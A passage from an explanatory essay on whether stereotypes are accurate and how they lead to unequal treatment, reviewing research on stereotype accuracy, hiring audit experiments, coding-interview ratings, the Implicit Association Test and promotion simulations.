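A high correlation doesn't rule out large errors. If 10, 20 and 30 percent of three groups have a trait, and someone guesses 10, 40 and 70 percent, the correlation is perfect although two of the guesses are at least double the true figures. Jussim and colleagues therefore also examine the size of errors. They count an estimate as accurate if it is within 10 percentage points of the true figure, which is a reasonable tolerance for college graduation but a loose one for rare traits. If 2 percent of a group commits some crime, an estimate of 12 percent counts as accurate even though it is six times the true rate. The representativeness model also predicts the worst distortion for rare traits.

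Other objections concern the benchmark. In the Quillette essay *Stereotypes Are Often Harmful, and Accurate*, the psychologist Noam Shpancer defends the accuracy findings but lists several difficulties. People describe themselves in flattering terms and compare themselves with others like them, so a German and an Italian who both call themselves punctual may not mean the same thing. This may partly explain why stereotypes of national character match personality questionnaires poorly but match measures of behaviour much better. People may also judge a group's average well but misjudge how much its members vary.

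The most serious difficulty for Shpancer is that stereotyping may have produced the trait. If teachers expect less of some pupils and teach them less, those pupils will learn less, and the teachers' expectation will match the test results only because they acted on it. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* (2026) reports that, across nations, the stereotype of women as the more caring sex was stronger where more women worked in caring jobs such as teaching. Eagly, one of the study's researchers, says that these stereotypes represent what people observe in daily life. Such observations can be accurate about who does a job, but they don't show who could do it.

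Bian and Cimpian object instead that the studies measure the wrong beliefs. Someone may know that only a tiny share of Muslims are terrorists and still hold the generic belief that "Muslims are terrorists". In one study they cite, people's agreement with generic claims predicted what they expected of an unfamiliar member of a category better than their numerical estimates did, with an effect 53 percent larger.

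Jussim answered in *Stereotype Accuracy is One of the Largest and Most Replicable Effects* that the critics had no data on how many stereotypes are generic beliefs. He also argued that someone who agrees with a generic claim need not think it is true of all or even most cases, since he would agree that Alaska is cold while knowing that Juneau has warm days. More broadly, he criticized psychologists for finding a mental process that could cause error and then assuming that it does, without comparing anyone's beliefs with the facts. This criticism applies to several experiments described earlier, including those on illusory correlation, which show how false beliefs can arise but not how many real stereotypes are false.

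Cimpian and Matthew Hammond later tested part of this disagreement. Hammond (2017), in *The Cognitive Structure of Social Stereotypes*, describes their aim as separating the generic beliefs in stereotypes from the statistical ones. Their published study found that the generic beliefs better predicted how people judged others. So Jussim is probably right that people know a good deal about how groups differ, but his critics are probably right that people don't rely mainly on that knowledge when they meet a stranger.

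### True beliefs that mislead about individuals

In the studies that Jussim and colleagues review, people given clear and relevant facts about a person rely on them heavily. The correlation between such facts and people's judgements averages about 0.70. For stereotypes it averages no more than 0.10, rising to 0.25 when people know nothing else about the person. This counts against the claim that people cling to stereotypes when they have better information. But even a correlation of 0.10 can matter, since it is roughly the difference between choosing 55 of every 100 people from one group and 45 of every 100 from another. When two applicants are equally qualified, the stereotype can decide who is chosen.

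Relying on a stereotype can raise accuracy overall while lowering it for some people. In one study that Jussim and colleagues describe, participants judged whether men were gay. Conservatives were more willing than liberals to use stereotypes, and they were more accurate about men who fitted the stereotypes and less accurate about men who didn't. The people misjudged are therefore those who don't fit their group's stereotype, such as the woman who intends to stay in an engineering job for 30 years.

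Gendler believes that people in an unequal society face a dilemma. Ignoring a base rate is an error, as the medical test example shows, but in such a society many accurate base rates concern race.

Gendler illustrates the problem with the historian John Hope Franklin, who hosted a dinner at the Cosmos Club in Washington in 1995, the night before he received the Presidential Medal of Freedom. A woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to fetch her coat. Franklin was one of very few Black members, and nearly all of the club's many attendants were Black, so her guess followed the base rate. Gendler concludes that someone in such a society must either ignore accurate information about race or absorb it and then work to suppress the associations it brings.

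The Cosmos Club is a weaker example than it looks, because the woman's reasoning was bad by the ordinary standards of probability. Franklin told her that all the attendants wore uniforms, and he was wearing a suit. If no attendant ever wears a suit, a man in a suit is almost certainly not an attendant, however many Black attendants there are. She used the base rate and overlooked this better evidence.

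The dilemma also rests on the claim that suppression is tiring. Gendler cites studies in which white students did worse on a test of mental control after talking with a Black person than with a white one, especially if they had strong associations on the Implicit Association Test. Researchers attributed this to depletion, the idea that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. In 2016, a replication by 23 laboratories found almost no depletion effect in a standard task. It didn't test conversations between people of different races, but it weakens the proposed explanation.

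In *Virtue, Social Knowledge, and Implicit Bias*, Madva answers the dilemma differently. He argues that the problem is how easily a stereotype comes to mind, not knowing about it. A sociologist can recall the figures on race and crime when writing about policing, yet not think of them when a Black colleague walks in. If people can learn to do this, they needn't choose between knowledge and fairness, but how well they can learn it is an open question.

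Puddifoot (2017), in *Dissolving the epistemic/ethical dilemma over implicit bias*, argues that avoiding automatic stereotyping is often the better choice even for someone who cares only about the truth. Once a stereotype comes to mind, people may remember details that fit it, interpret ambiguous behaviour to match it and give less credence to what the person says. An accurate figure for women's average length of service may improve a hiring manager's first guess about a female applicant but then lead him to misread her CV. How often the harm outweighs the gain is an empirical question. Jussim and colleagues note that the few studies of it usually find that stereotypes make judgements of individuals more accurate.

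A statistic can also be correct and still be a poor guide to new cases. Munton (2019), in *Beyond accuracy*, distinguishes a statistic's accuracy from its projectability, meaning the range of new cases to which it applies. If every coin in a man's pocket is a nickel, that gives him no reason to expect the next coin he receives to be one. Likewise, an employer may know that few of the women it hired in the past reached senior posts. If those women lacked mentors and the firm now provides mentors, the old figure is accurate but no guide to how new hires will do. A strength of the argument is that it applies to any statistic, so it needs no special rule for beliefs about race or sex. In a later paper, *Lost in (Modal) Space* (2023), Munton adds that keeping beliefs in line with how things are may make it harder to learn how they could be, which can be a reason to neglect some base rates about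 groups.

### When being probably right is not enough

Some philosophers think that possible harm to others affects what a person may reasonably believe. Bolinger, in *The rational impermissibility of accepting (some) racial generalizations*, defends a version of this view about acceptance, which means taking something for granted and no longer considering that it might be false. Everyone does this constantly, as when a person planning to buy groceries doesn't consider whether the shop has burned down.

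Bolinger's main test for whether someone may take something for granted is whether becoming certain of it would change what they ought to do. Suppose the woman at the Cosmos Club had a 95 percent chance of being right that Franklin was an attendant. If she were certain, handing him the ticket would be best. But she isn't, and she could easily ask him politely or look for a uniform. If insulting a guest is 50 times as bad as the trouble of checking, then a 5 percent chance of insulting one is 2.5 times as bad, so she should check. Since certainty would change her best action, she may not take it for granted that he is an attendant.

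This is the same calculation as in error management theory, except that Bolinger counts the losses of the person judged. She also argues that errors based on race repeatedly affect the same people, so each error adds to the wrong done by the others.

Bolinger uses a well-known legal puzzle to show that the difficulty isn't just a low probability. A bus injures someone in a town where one company, whose buses are all blue, runs 90 percent of the buses. It seems wrong to hold that company liable on the percentage alone. Yet if two companies had equal fleets, and a witness who is right 80 percent of the time said the bus was blue, a court could rule against the blue company, although the probability would be lower. Bolinger argues that this is because some evidence entitles people to dismiss the chance of error, and a bare statistic about a group often doesn't.

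The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a "rational racist", whose beliefs seem to follow the evidence, still wrongs the people he holds them about, even before he does anything. Many people would reply that what is at stake doesn't affect whether evidence supports a belief, and that only actions can wrong anyone. The 2023 thesis *Why Are Some Statistical Generalizations Epistemically Risky?* criticises philosophers who explain what is wrong with such beliefs by their moral stakes, because they assume that the statistics are good evidence without examining whether they are reliable.

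These objections don't rule out a less controversial point, that it is an error to treat a likelihood as knowledge about an individual. The Prindle Institute's *Stereotyping and Statistical Generalization* discusses a judge who saw the Black lawyer Bryan Stevenson in court and presumed that he was the defendant. The judge acted as if he knew this, not as if it were merely likely. The essay adds that the insult would be the same if the statistics behind his presumption were accurate. An insurer that charges by age, by contrast, doesn't claim to know anything about the individual.

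### Bias that serves a motive

The arguments so far treat people who stereotype as trying to judge correctly. Three theories hold that much social bias has another purpose.

According to social identity theory, which Henri Tajfel and John Turner developed in the 1970s, people draw part of their self-esteem from the groups they belong to, so they want their own group to compare well with others. The main evidence comes from minimal-group experiments, in which the groups have no history, conflict or contact. In the best-known one, which Tajfel and colleagues published in 1971, schoolboys in Bristol believed they had been grouped by whether they preferred paintings by Klee or by Kandinsky, but the groups were random. Each boy then divided small sums of money between two others, whom he knew only by code number and group. He couldn't give himself anything.

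One set of options ranged from 7 points for a boy in the chooser's own group and 1 for a boy in the other group, through 13 each, to 19 and 25. The last option gave the chooser's group the most. Many boys were fairly even-handed, but their choices leaned towards the first option, which gave their group less money but more than the other group got. The shortcut account has trouble explaining this result, because the boys had no stereotype of people who like Klee, could see every payoff, and had no hidden facts about anyone to guess.

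Another possible explanation is that each boy favoured his own group because he expected its members to favour him. In 1993 David Karp, Toshio Yamagishi and colleagues told participants that their own payment was fixed, so nobody could repay them, and the favouritism disappeared. If this explanation is right, the favouritism is partly a mental shortcut, in which people apply their habit of expecting help from their own side to a meaningless group. Later experiments have found some favouritism, though less, even when participants could expect nothing in return, so both explanations are probably partly true.

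Social dominance theory, which Jim Sidanius and Felicia Pratto set out in the 1990s, holds that people differ in how much they want some groups to rank above others. People who score high on a questionnaire measuring this preference tend to be more prejudiced against a range of low-status groups. The shortcut account doesn't imply that people with the same information would differ in this way. However, the evidence is mostly correlational, and someone who already dislikes a group may come to favour hierarchy to justify that dislike.

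System justification theory, proposed by John Jost and Mahzarin Banaji in 1994, holds that people want to see existing social arrangements as fair, even when those arrangements harm them. If so, members of low-status groups should sometimes favour higher-status groups, which is harder to predict from the other two theories. On the race version of the Implicit Association Test, Black Americans on average don't show the strong preference for their own group that white Americans show. But people who grow up with the same films and news may learn the same associations without wanting to defend the system.

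Motives are easier to see in how people react to those who don't fit a stereotype. *Women at work* (2024), a review of workplace research, separates descriptive stereotypes, about what men and women are like, from prescriptive ones, about what they should be like. Someone who used a stereotype only to predict would be surprised by an exception and might revise the belief. But people often also object to exceptions, such as a woman who is a superb rocket engineer, according to the University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society* (2026). Accuracy studies don't measure this disapproval, because a demand that people be a certain way is neither accurate nor inaccurate.

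### Time, information and incentives

Bias that comes only from mental shortcuts should shrink when people have more time, more information and a reason to be careful, while bias that comes from motives should persist. The evidence on information favours the shortcut account, since relevant facts about a person reduce the influence of stereotypes from 0.25 to 0.10 or less. The minimal-group experiments favour motives. Axt and To cite a study in which paying people had no effect on their tendency to favour attractive candidates. This shows that laziness didn't cause the bias, but the bias may still have been unintentional, because people can't correct an influence they don't notice.

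Persistence alone doesn't show whether a bias comes from motives or mental shortcuts. The four-year-olds who kept expecting pagons to be friendly had no stake in the belief, and a player in Toma City could hold a false belief through 40 rounds without wanting to. Motivated people may also use extra time to find better excuses. Better tests are whether a bias disadvantages the person's own group, whether it varies with people's attitudes to hierarchy, and whether they resent exceptions. On all three, motives appear to explain some bias that mental shortcuts don't.

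The cognitive account therefore covers cases in which people want to judge others accurately but fail, either because they hold a false or exaggerated belief about a group or because they give a true one too much weight when judging an individual. It doesn't cover people who want their own group to do better than others or who punish others for not conforming to their expected role. It also doesn't cover decisions that rest on sound predictions but are still unfair, because those decisions involve no error of judgement.

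## How stereotypes lead to unequal treatment

People can hold a stereotype for years without treating anyone unfairly because of it. For the stereotype to harm someone, another person has to notice their group, think of the stereotype, use it to interpret the evidence about them, and act on that interpretation. The mistake then lasts unless something corrects it. The process can stop at any of these steps.

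### From noticing a group to rejecting a person

The recruiter from the opening example can see from a name that an applicant is a woman without thinking of his belief that women leave jobs sooner. In 1991 the psychologists Daniel Gilbert and Gregory Hixon showed students a video of an assistant holding up cards with incomplete words, such as "poli_e". When the assistant was Asian, students more often completed the words to match stereotypes of Asian people, such as "polite". Students who had to remember an eight-digit number at the same time did not. In another experiment, distraction made students rely more on a stereotype that had already come to mind. A busy recruiter may therefore be less likely to think of a stereotype but more likely to use one he has thought of. The experiments were small, so they are weak evidence on their own.

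Stereotypes that come to mind have the most influence when the evidence is unclear. *Early release from prison in time of COVID-19* (Miranda, Costa-Lopes et al., 2021) reviews research in which people who had been thinking about stereotypes of Black people saw more hostility in an ambiguous act. Other participants who weighed complicated evidence of guilt remembered more of the negative information about low-status groups.

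Teamwork is ambiguous in a similar way, because outsiders can't tell who did what. *Insidious Nonetheless* (Du, Nordell and Joseph, 2021) cites a finding that each co-authored paper raises a male economist's chance of tenure by 8.2 percent and a woman's by 5.6 percent. It also cites a study of surgeons in which a man had to lose three patients before his referrals fell as much as a woman's did after one death. Neither study randomly assigned economists to teams or surgeons to patients, so unmeasured differences may explain part of these gaps.

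To affect a decision, the stereotype must also fit the case. Miranda and colleagues asked 180 white participants in Portugal whether they would support releasing certain prisoners early during the pandemic. Some read about two car thieves, one Black and one white, and others read about two embezzlers, also one Black and one white. An earlier test had shown that car theft was a stereotypically Black crime. Participants were less willing to release the Black car thief than the white one, but this was not true of the embezzlers. General hostility to Black people should have counted against the Black embezzler too. Everyone read the Black prisoner's file first, which might explain some of the difference in support for the two men, but not why that difference depended on the crime.

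People who interpret evidence in a biased way may not act on that bias. In simulations where participants must quickly decide whether to shoot someone, both police officers and members of the public show racial bias in their response times. Miranda and colleagues report that police training nevertheless kept officers from wrongly shooting Black targets more often than white ones.

Decisions can even go against the stereotype. In a 2012 experiment by Corinne Moss-Racusin and colleagues, science professors rated an applicant for a laboratory manager's job as less competent when the application had a woman's name. *Are STEM Faculty Biased Against Female Applicants?*, by Honeycutt, Lewis and colleagues, repeated the experiment with the same materials. According to the blog post *More Evidence of Biases Against Men than Against Women in Faculty Hiring*, more than 1,100 professors favoured the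 woman across three experiments. Professors may have changed their beliefs since 2012, or they may have wanted to hire more women regardless of their beliefs.

In the last step, employers fail to learn that a stereotype is wrong because they never see how rejected applicants would have done, as in the Toma City game. But those applicants can go to competitors, and the economist Gary Becker argued in 1957 that employers who turn away good workers will lose money to those who hire them. That pressure is weak if the competitors believe the same stereotype.

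### Taste, accurate beliefs and inaccurate beliefs

Economists classify discrimination by its cause. Becker described taste-based discrimination, in which an employer dislikes dealing with a group and will give up some profit to avoid it. In the early 1970s Edmund Phelps and Kenneth Arrow set out the theory of statistical discrimination, in which an employer judges individuals by their group's average and need not dislike the group. More recent work distinguishes statistical discrimination based on accurate beliefs about the average from that based on inaccurate ones.

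Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre (2025), in *Decoding Gender Bias in Interviews*, set out the difference in a short model. An interviewer sees a candidate perform at level θ (theta) and believes that the candidate's group has an average skill of μ (mu). The interviewer's estimate of the candidate's skill is

estimate = s × θ + (1 − s) × μ

The weight s on a person's performance, between 0 and 1, is higher when the performance is more reliable evidence. The rest of the weight goes to the group average. Suppose an interviewer believes men average 70 points and women 66, and a man and a woman both score 80. If s is 0.5, he estimates 75 for the man and 73 for the woman. If a better test raises s to 0.8, the estimates are 78 and 77.2, so the gap shrinks from 2 points to 0.8.

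Another interviewer might believe that both groups average 70 but take two points off every woman because he dislikes working with women. His ratings would also differ by two points, and nobody could tell the two men apart from one set of ratings. To separate the explanations, researchers need to know how skilled the groups really are and what interviewers expect, or they need to change the evidence and see what happens. Averaged over all candidates, the gap that comes from beliefs is

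average gap = s × real gap + (1 − s) × believed gap

| Reason for discrimination | Real gap in skill | Believed gap in skill | Average gap in ratings as evidence improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taste | Not needed | Not needed | Stays the same |
| Accurate belief | Yes | Same as the real gap | Stays the same |
| Inaccurate belief | None, or smaller than believed | Too large | Shrinks towards the real gap |

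The last row best fits the view of social bias as a cognitive bias. Taste-based discrimination comes from prejudice, and acting on an accurate belief that is correctly weighed involves no error of judgement.

#### Experiments that measure beliefs

An experiment by the economist Aislinn Bohren and colleagues showed how easily researchers can mistake discrimination based on a false belief for discrimination based on dislike. *Identifying and Overcoming Gender Barriers in Tech* (Feld, Ip and colleagues, 2022) describes how online participants played employers and chose among workers who had done a simple mathematics task. They hired Americans less often than Indians, although the two groups had done equally well. The employers wrongly believed that Indians were better at the task, and this explained much of their preference. A researcher who assumed that the employers knew the groups had done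 equally well would attribute the whole preference to a dislike of hiring Americans.

In an earlier study, Bohren and colleagues posted questions under male and female names on an online mathematics forum. Questions from new accounts got lower ratings if the name was female, but the gap reversed among accounts with a strong record. A fixed dislike of women would not explain this reversal. It makes sense if people thought women had to be better than men to earn the same record, and at least some people were wrong about how men and women compared at the start.

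Feld and colleagues applied the method in a real labour market. They advertised a programming job in the United States and gave applicants a computer-scored Python test. They showed basic profiles of the applicants to 625 technology workers, nearly 90 percent of whom had helped to hire programmers. These "employers" guessed each applicant's score and could earn more for accurate guesses. The hiring was already over and they would never work with the applicants, so personal dislike was unlikely to affect their guesses.

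Employers guessed that women had scored 0.12 standard deviations lower than men. A standard deviation measures the spread of scores, and a gap of 0.12 would put the average woman at about the 45th percentile of men. The gap was as large as 0.39 after Feld and colleagues adjusted for other facts in the profiles. When employers also saw the results of an aptitude test, they guessed that women had done slightly better than men, by 0.05 standard deviations. When they saw a personality test, the gap was 0.01. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero. This fits the table's last row, since better information removed the gap.

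In the study by Feld and colleagues, employers seem to have neglected selection. More men than women in the general population can probably program, but the women who apply for a programming job are not typical of all women. Employers adjusted too little for this, and female employers did not adjust at all, which may be why female employers underestimated women more than male employers did. Feld and colleagues found no support for the representativeness model's prediction that employers overweight a group's most distinctive trait.

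It is less certain that the employers were wrong than the name of the experiment's category suggests. Women scored 0.06 standard deviations below men on the Python test, which is not a statistically significant difference. But only about 70 of the 318 applicants were women, so the margin of error runs from roughly 0.35 below men to 0.22 above, and the employers' guess of 0.12 below is well within that range. The evidence that employers expected a gap, and that more information removed it, is stronger than the evidence that no gap existed.

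### Sending fictitious applications

Other researchers study real hiring decisions without the employers' knowledge. They send out fictitious applications that differ only in the applicant's name and count how many employers reply. Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan's 2004 experiment in Boston and Chicago made the method famous. Applications with names common among white Americans, such as Emily and Greg, received about 50 percent more callbacks than those with names common among Black Americans, such as Lakisha and Jamal.

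*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), by the economists Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, reports the largest experiment of this kind in the United States. They sent more than 83,000 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 of the country's biggest companies. Employers contacted about 25 percent of the applicants with distinctively white names and 23 percent of those with distinctively Black names. The gap was 2.1 percentage points, so applicants with white names were contacted about 9 percent more often.

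Racial gaps varied widely between companies. The fifth of companies with the largest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Companies with larger gaps also tended to be less profitable, as Becker's argument implies, though the correlation doesn't show which caused which. Men and women received almost the same number of contacts on average because companies that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

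In 2017, Lincoln Quillian and colleagues pooled 28 American hiring experiments carried out since 1989 and found that white applicants received 36 percent more callbacks than equally qualified Black applicants and 24 percent more than Latino applicants. The gap between white and Black applicants had not narrowed in 25 years. In 2023, Quillian and John Lee pooled 90 experiments, with more than 170,000 applications in six Western countries, and again found no general decline in discrimination, though it had fallen in France, from a high level, and risen in the Netherlands.

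The smaller racial gap that Kline and colleagues found is not good evidence of progress, because they tested only very large companies. Among these companies, those with more centralised recruiting had smaller gaps, and earlier experiments often included small employers without personnel departments.

The trend for gender is different. In 2023 Michael Schaerer and colleagues combined 85 experiments from 1976 to 2020, covering about 360,000 applications. Employers once discriminated against women applying for stereotypically male or gender-neutral jobs, but that bias shrank until it disappeared or slightly reversed. Discrimination against men applying for stereotypically female jobs did not change. Schaerer and colleagues also asked scientists and members of the public to predict these results, and both groups overestimated the bias against women.

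Gender bias in universities is an especially contentious subject. *Organized Dogmatism Controls the Message about Gender Bias in the Academy* (2026) argues that the strongest studies often find no bias against women in areas such as hiring, grants and salaries, and that researchers cite these studies too rarely.

Application experiments measure only the first stage of hiring, so a gap at this stage may understate the total. In 2020 Quillian and colleagues examined the few experiments that followed applicants, played by actors or trained testers, through to a job offer. Applicants from the majority group received 53 percent more callbacks than those from minorities, and 145 percent more offers. Similarly, an absence of bias against women's names doesn't rule out bias later, when an interviewer meets the applicants. Application experiments also can't separate race from everything else that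 a name suggests, such as social class.

### Coding interviews, live and on paper

Amer and colleagues studied that later stage on a website where programmers practise for job interviews. Two users meet by video and take turns solving a programming problem in a shared text editor while the other watches. They then rate each other on several measures, including code quality, problem solving and communication. Across about 60,000 interviews, women's ratings for code quality and problem solving were about 12 percent of a standard deviation lower than men's, while women and men received the same ratings for communication. The gaps were similar whether the interviewer was male or female.

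Part of the gap reflects performance. The website later introduced automated tests of whether a program gave the right answers, and men passed slightly more of them. Accounting for these results reduced the gap from 11 to 8 percent of a standard deviation. The researchers used two experiments to explain the rest.

In 2017 the website introduced the tests to some pairs of users before others, largely at random. Where the tests were available, 71 percent of users ran them, and the interviewer could see the results before choosing a rating. If interviewers had underrated women because they wrongly expected them to write worse code, seeing the results should have narrowed the gap in ratings between men and women. Ratings rose for both sexes, but the gap did not narrow.

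The researchers then took 456 programs that users had written in these interviews and paid computer science students to rate them without video. Each student rated four programs, two with the writer's first name and a picture that showed the writer's sex, and two with only an initial. There was no gender gap in either condition, although there had been one for the same programs in the live interviews.

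These results are hard to fit into the economists' table:

- **Accurate beliefs** require a real difference in skill. Students who didn't know the writer's sex rated women's code no lower than men's, and the margin of error excludes a gap as large as the one in live interviews.
- **Inaccurate beliefs** should have led interviewers to rely less on sex once they had test results. The students also expected about the same performance from men and women when the researchers asked them directly.
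- **Taste**, in Becker's sense of a fixed penalty, should appear as soon as the evaluator knows that the writer is a woman. Showing a name made no difference.

Amer and colleagues conclude that live interaction activates stereotypes in a way that a name alone does not, probably without the interviewer's awareness. They offer three more pieces of evidence, none conclusive.

The gap was twice as large among interviewers who had studied in parts of the United States where people's Implicit Association Test scores link science more strongly with men. It was also wider by 2.6 percent of a standard deviation for each extra 15 minutes the two people spent together. That figure is down from 4 percent in an earlier version, *Decoding Gender Bias* (2024), and is no longer statistically significant in the most demanding analysis, which compares ratings by the same interviewer.

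Finally, the researchers had a language model analyse 189 interviews that a similar website had put on YouTube. It rated interviewers as harsher, more impatient and more condescending when the candidate was a woman, and rated women as more apologetic. All of these traits were associated with lower ratings. But only about 13 of the interviews (7 percent) had a female candidate, and the people in the videos had agreed to make them public.

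An alternative explanation is that interviewers see how a solution came about, including the false starts and hints, so they could fairly rate two identical finished programs differently. Amer and colleagues found that women took no longer than men to write their code and communicated equally well, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also accept that what they call implicit bias could be a taste for discrimination that appears only after longer contact. Their experiments are therefore evidence against the standard version of taste-based discrimination, but they don't establish what kind of bias appears on video.

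The pattern for race was different. *Does Better Information Reduce Gender Discrimination in the Technology Industry?* (Amer, Craig and Van Effenterre, 2023), an earlier version of the study, found that coders who were neither white nor East Asian got lower ratings than others who performed equally well, and that the first name alone was enough to widen the gap. Application experiments that use names also find bias by race but, on average, very little by gender.

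The live interviews seem to have a modest effect on careers. The researchers estimate that closing the gap in code ratings would make a woman 0.62 percentage points more likely to get a job at one of six leading technology companies soon after graduating. That would increase the number of women in software engineering at those companies by 2.3 percent.

### How well the Implicit Association Test predicts behaviour

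The regional result above uses the average scores of many people. Individual IAT scores predict behaviour much less well. The largest review, a 2019 analysis by Benedek Kurdi and colleagues, covered 217 research reports with about 36,000 participants. The correlation between people's scores and how they treated members of different groups averaged about 0.10, so the scores account for about 1 percent of the variation in behaviour. The results varied a great deal between studies, and the correlations were stronger when the measures of association and behaviour matched closely.

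Greenwald, Banaji and Brian Nosek argued in 2015 that even such small effects can matter because they affect many people or the same person repeatedly. A slight bias among thousands of police officers could lead to many extra stops of Black drivers. Frederick Oswald, Gregory Mitchell and colleagues, who had published a more sceptical review in 2013, replied that nobody had shown that effects accumulate this way. Biases might vary from one occasion to the next, or cancel out if some people are biased the other way.

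The correlation between Implicit Association Test (IAT) scores and discriminatory behavior measures how well the scores distinguish people who discriminate more from people who discriminate less. A low correlation is therefore a good reason not to screen recruiters with the IAT, but it does not show how much discrimination there is. If every interviewer marked women down by the same amount, the correlation would be zero even if that amount were large.

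Another possibility is that the test measures situations better than people. Keith Payne and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a person's surroundings bring associations to mind, which would explain why individual scores change from week to week while city and county averages are fairly stable. The larger gender gap among interviewers from certain regions fits this idea, but people in those regions may also differ in what they openly believe.

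### Small biases over several promotions

Companies make it easier to study whether small biases build up, because the same people face a series of similar decisions. Suppose that 5,000 men and 5,000 women join a company and do equally good work, but bias in their managers' ratings puts the average man 0.2 standard deviations above the average woman. Sex then explains only 1 percent of the variation in ratings. The company promotes the best-rated fifth of its staff.

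In the first round, 22.8 percent of the men and 17.2 percent of the women are in the top fifth. A woman's chance is about three quarters of a man's, because a small shift in the average makes a larger difference near the top of the scale. If managers rate the promoted staff again with the same bias and promote the top fifth each time, the results are as follows.

| Level | Number of people | Women | Share of women |
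|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 5,000 | 50% |
| 2 | 2,000 | 860 | 43% |
| 3 | 400 | 145 | 36% |
| 4 | 80 | 24 | 30% |
| 5 | 16 | 4 | 24% |

The result depends on assuming that the bias applies again at each level. If each person kept a single rating for their whole career, women would hold about a third of the 16 top jobs instead of a quarter.

Richard Martell, David Lane and Cynthia Emrich published the best-known simulation of this process in 1996. The simulated company began with equal numbers of men and women at each of its eight levels. When sex explained 1 percent of the variation in ratings, women ended up with 35 percent of the top jobs. When it explained 5 percent, they ended up with 29 percent.

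Du and colleagues replaced this general bias with six specific ones that earlier research had documented. For example, women in their model get less credit for successes, more blame for failures and fewer of the "stretch" projects that get people noticed. Projects succeed or fail purely by chance. Sex explains about 2 percent of the variation in credit, an average difference of 3 percent, yet men still come to dominate the upper levels.

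In the simulation, the most frequent biases had the most effect. Undervaluing a woman's success makes little difference each time, but it happens on many projects. Stretch projects count three times as much as ordinary ones, but they are too rare for missing them to change the gender balance at every level. Women who reached the top had more past successes than the men at that level. Researchers could look for the same pattern in the records of real companies.

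Meldgin, Mitchell and Oswald (2024), in *Modeling Gender Differences in the Job Promotion Process*, repeated the 1996 simulation and found that the men's advantage depends on special conditions. The bias must stay constant, people must leave at random and at a low rate, and the advantage takes decades of ordinary promotion cycles to build up. The bias had less effect when leaving depended more on performance. A difference in the spread of men's and women's ratings could matter more than a difference in their averages, because the few people with extremely high ratings get the top jobs. Mitchell and Oswald are also among the critics of the claims about the IAT.

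A Press Herald column describes a study of an unnamed company where a woman's chance of promotion in a given year was 1 to 2 percent lower than a man's. Almost half of the gap was associated with lower ratings of women's "potential". Rating potential means guessing about the future, which leaves much more room for stereotypes than rating past work does. The column does not settle whether so small a difference is a measurement error or builds up over a career.

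Small biases can accumulate if they consistently favour the same group. Experiments with job applications suggest that this is more likely for race than for gender, since companies differ in which sex they favour. A woman who has a manager biased against women in one job and a manager who prefers women in the next may lose little overall.

### Expectations that make themselves true

In the simulations, bias changes only how managers see people's work. Dylan Glover, Amanda Pallais and William Pariente found in 2017 that it can also change the work itself. They studied newly hired cashiers in a French supermarket chain, many of whom came from North African or sub-Saharan African families. The cashiers had little control over their schedules, so the manager on duty varied from day to day almost at random. The researchers used an IAT to measure how strongly the managers associated minority names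 with poor work.

On days with a more biased manager, minority cashiers were absent more often, scanned items more slowly and took longer between customers. Other cashiers' work did not decline in the same way. The biased managers spent less time with minority cashiers, who apparently put in less effort as a result. The managers did not seem openly hostile to them.

On days with unbiased managers, minority cashiers performed better than the others, but over all days the two groups performed equally. The researchers suggest that the chain had held minority applicants to a higher standard because it expected them to perform worse under its existing managers. A personnel officer looking at the records would see equal performance and no reason to change anything. The belief that minority applicants need to be better than others to perform equally well would be accurate at that company, but its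 managers' bias would have made it true.

An employer who relies on a correct group average may be relying on the results of someone else's bias, which weakens the distinction between accurate and inaccurate statistical discrimination. Similarly, Amer and colleagues note that hiring managers may read interview ratings without any bias of their own and still pass on the interviewers' bias. Bohren and colleagues call this systemic discrimination.

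### Discrimination without a biased decision-maker

Many sociologists and legal scholars argue that individual psychology is the wrong starting point for explaining unequal treatment, because rules and institutions can keep groups unequal by themselves, as recruiting through employees' contacts does.

A lawsuit against Duke Power, an electricity company in North Carolina, is the classic case of a rule that disadvantages one group even when applied equally. Until 1965 the company let Black employees work only in its lowest-paid department. It then opened the other departments to everyone but required a high-school diploma or a passing score on two tests. According to the 1960 census, 34 percent of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12 percent of Black men, so the diploma requirement alone would have excluded most Black applicants. White employees without diplomas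 who had joined before the requirement continued to do the jobs well. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled that the company could not use such a requirement unless it related to the job, regardless of the company's intentions.

The structure of careers can also reduce women's share of top jobs. Companies often distinguish "line" jobs, which run the main business, from "staff" jobs, which support it. Women tend to hold more of the staff jobs, which seldom lead to the top. *Simulating Gender Stratification* (Robison-Cox, Martell and Emrich, 2007) added this division to a promotion model. Even with no bias in ratings, women made up only 25 to 30 percent of the simulated chief executives. With a 5 percent bias, they made up 5 to 10 percent, depending on company size.

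Stereotypes often influenced the people who wrote the rules and sorted men and women into different jobs, as defenders of the cognitive account can point out. But the rules still apply after those people have left, so retraining the clerk at Duke Power would have changed nothing. The objection therefore does not refute the claim that stereotypes cause unequal treatment, but it weakens the idea that correcting people's judgement would be enough to end it.

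Institutions also affect how much influence individual bias has. Du and colleagues cite studies of managers, law students, the Israeli army and blue-collar workers in which women faced more bias where there were fewer of them. A company that promotes few women may therefore make further promotions of women less likely. Being in the minority does not seem to hold men back in the same way, and they often advance quickly in occupations where most of their colleagues are women. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to the norms of the wider society, which favour men even where a particular workplace does not.

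The experiment by Kline and colleagues offers the best evidence that both individual recruiters and their employers matter. A company's racial gap tended to be similar across locations and over time, even though different people were reading the applications. Industry alone explained about half of the variation in this gap between companies. Individual recruiters presumably made many of the decisions, but something about their employers, such as whom they hired as recruiters or how much discretion they gave them, consistently affected a Black applicant's chances.

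## How developers' assumptions enter technology

Duke Power's diploma rule excluded Black applicants no matter who enforced it, and software can work the same way. A designer's idea of the typical user, or a manager's choice of what to measure, becomes part of a product that may be used to judge millions of people long after both have left. Assumptions can enter when a team imagines its users, chooses what the system should predict, collects data, has people label it, and decides what to test.

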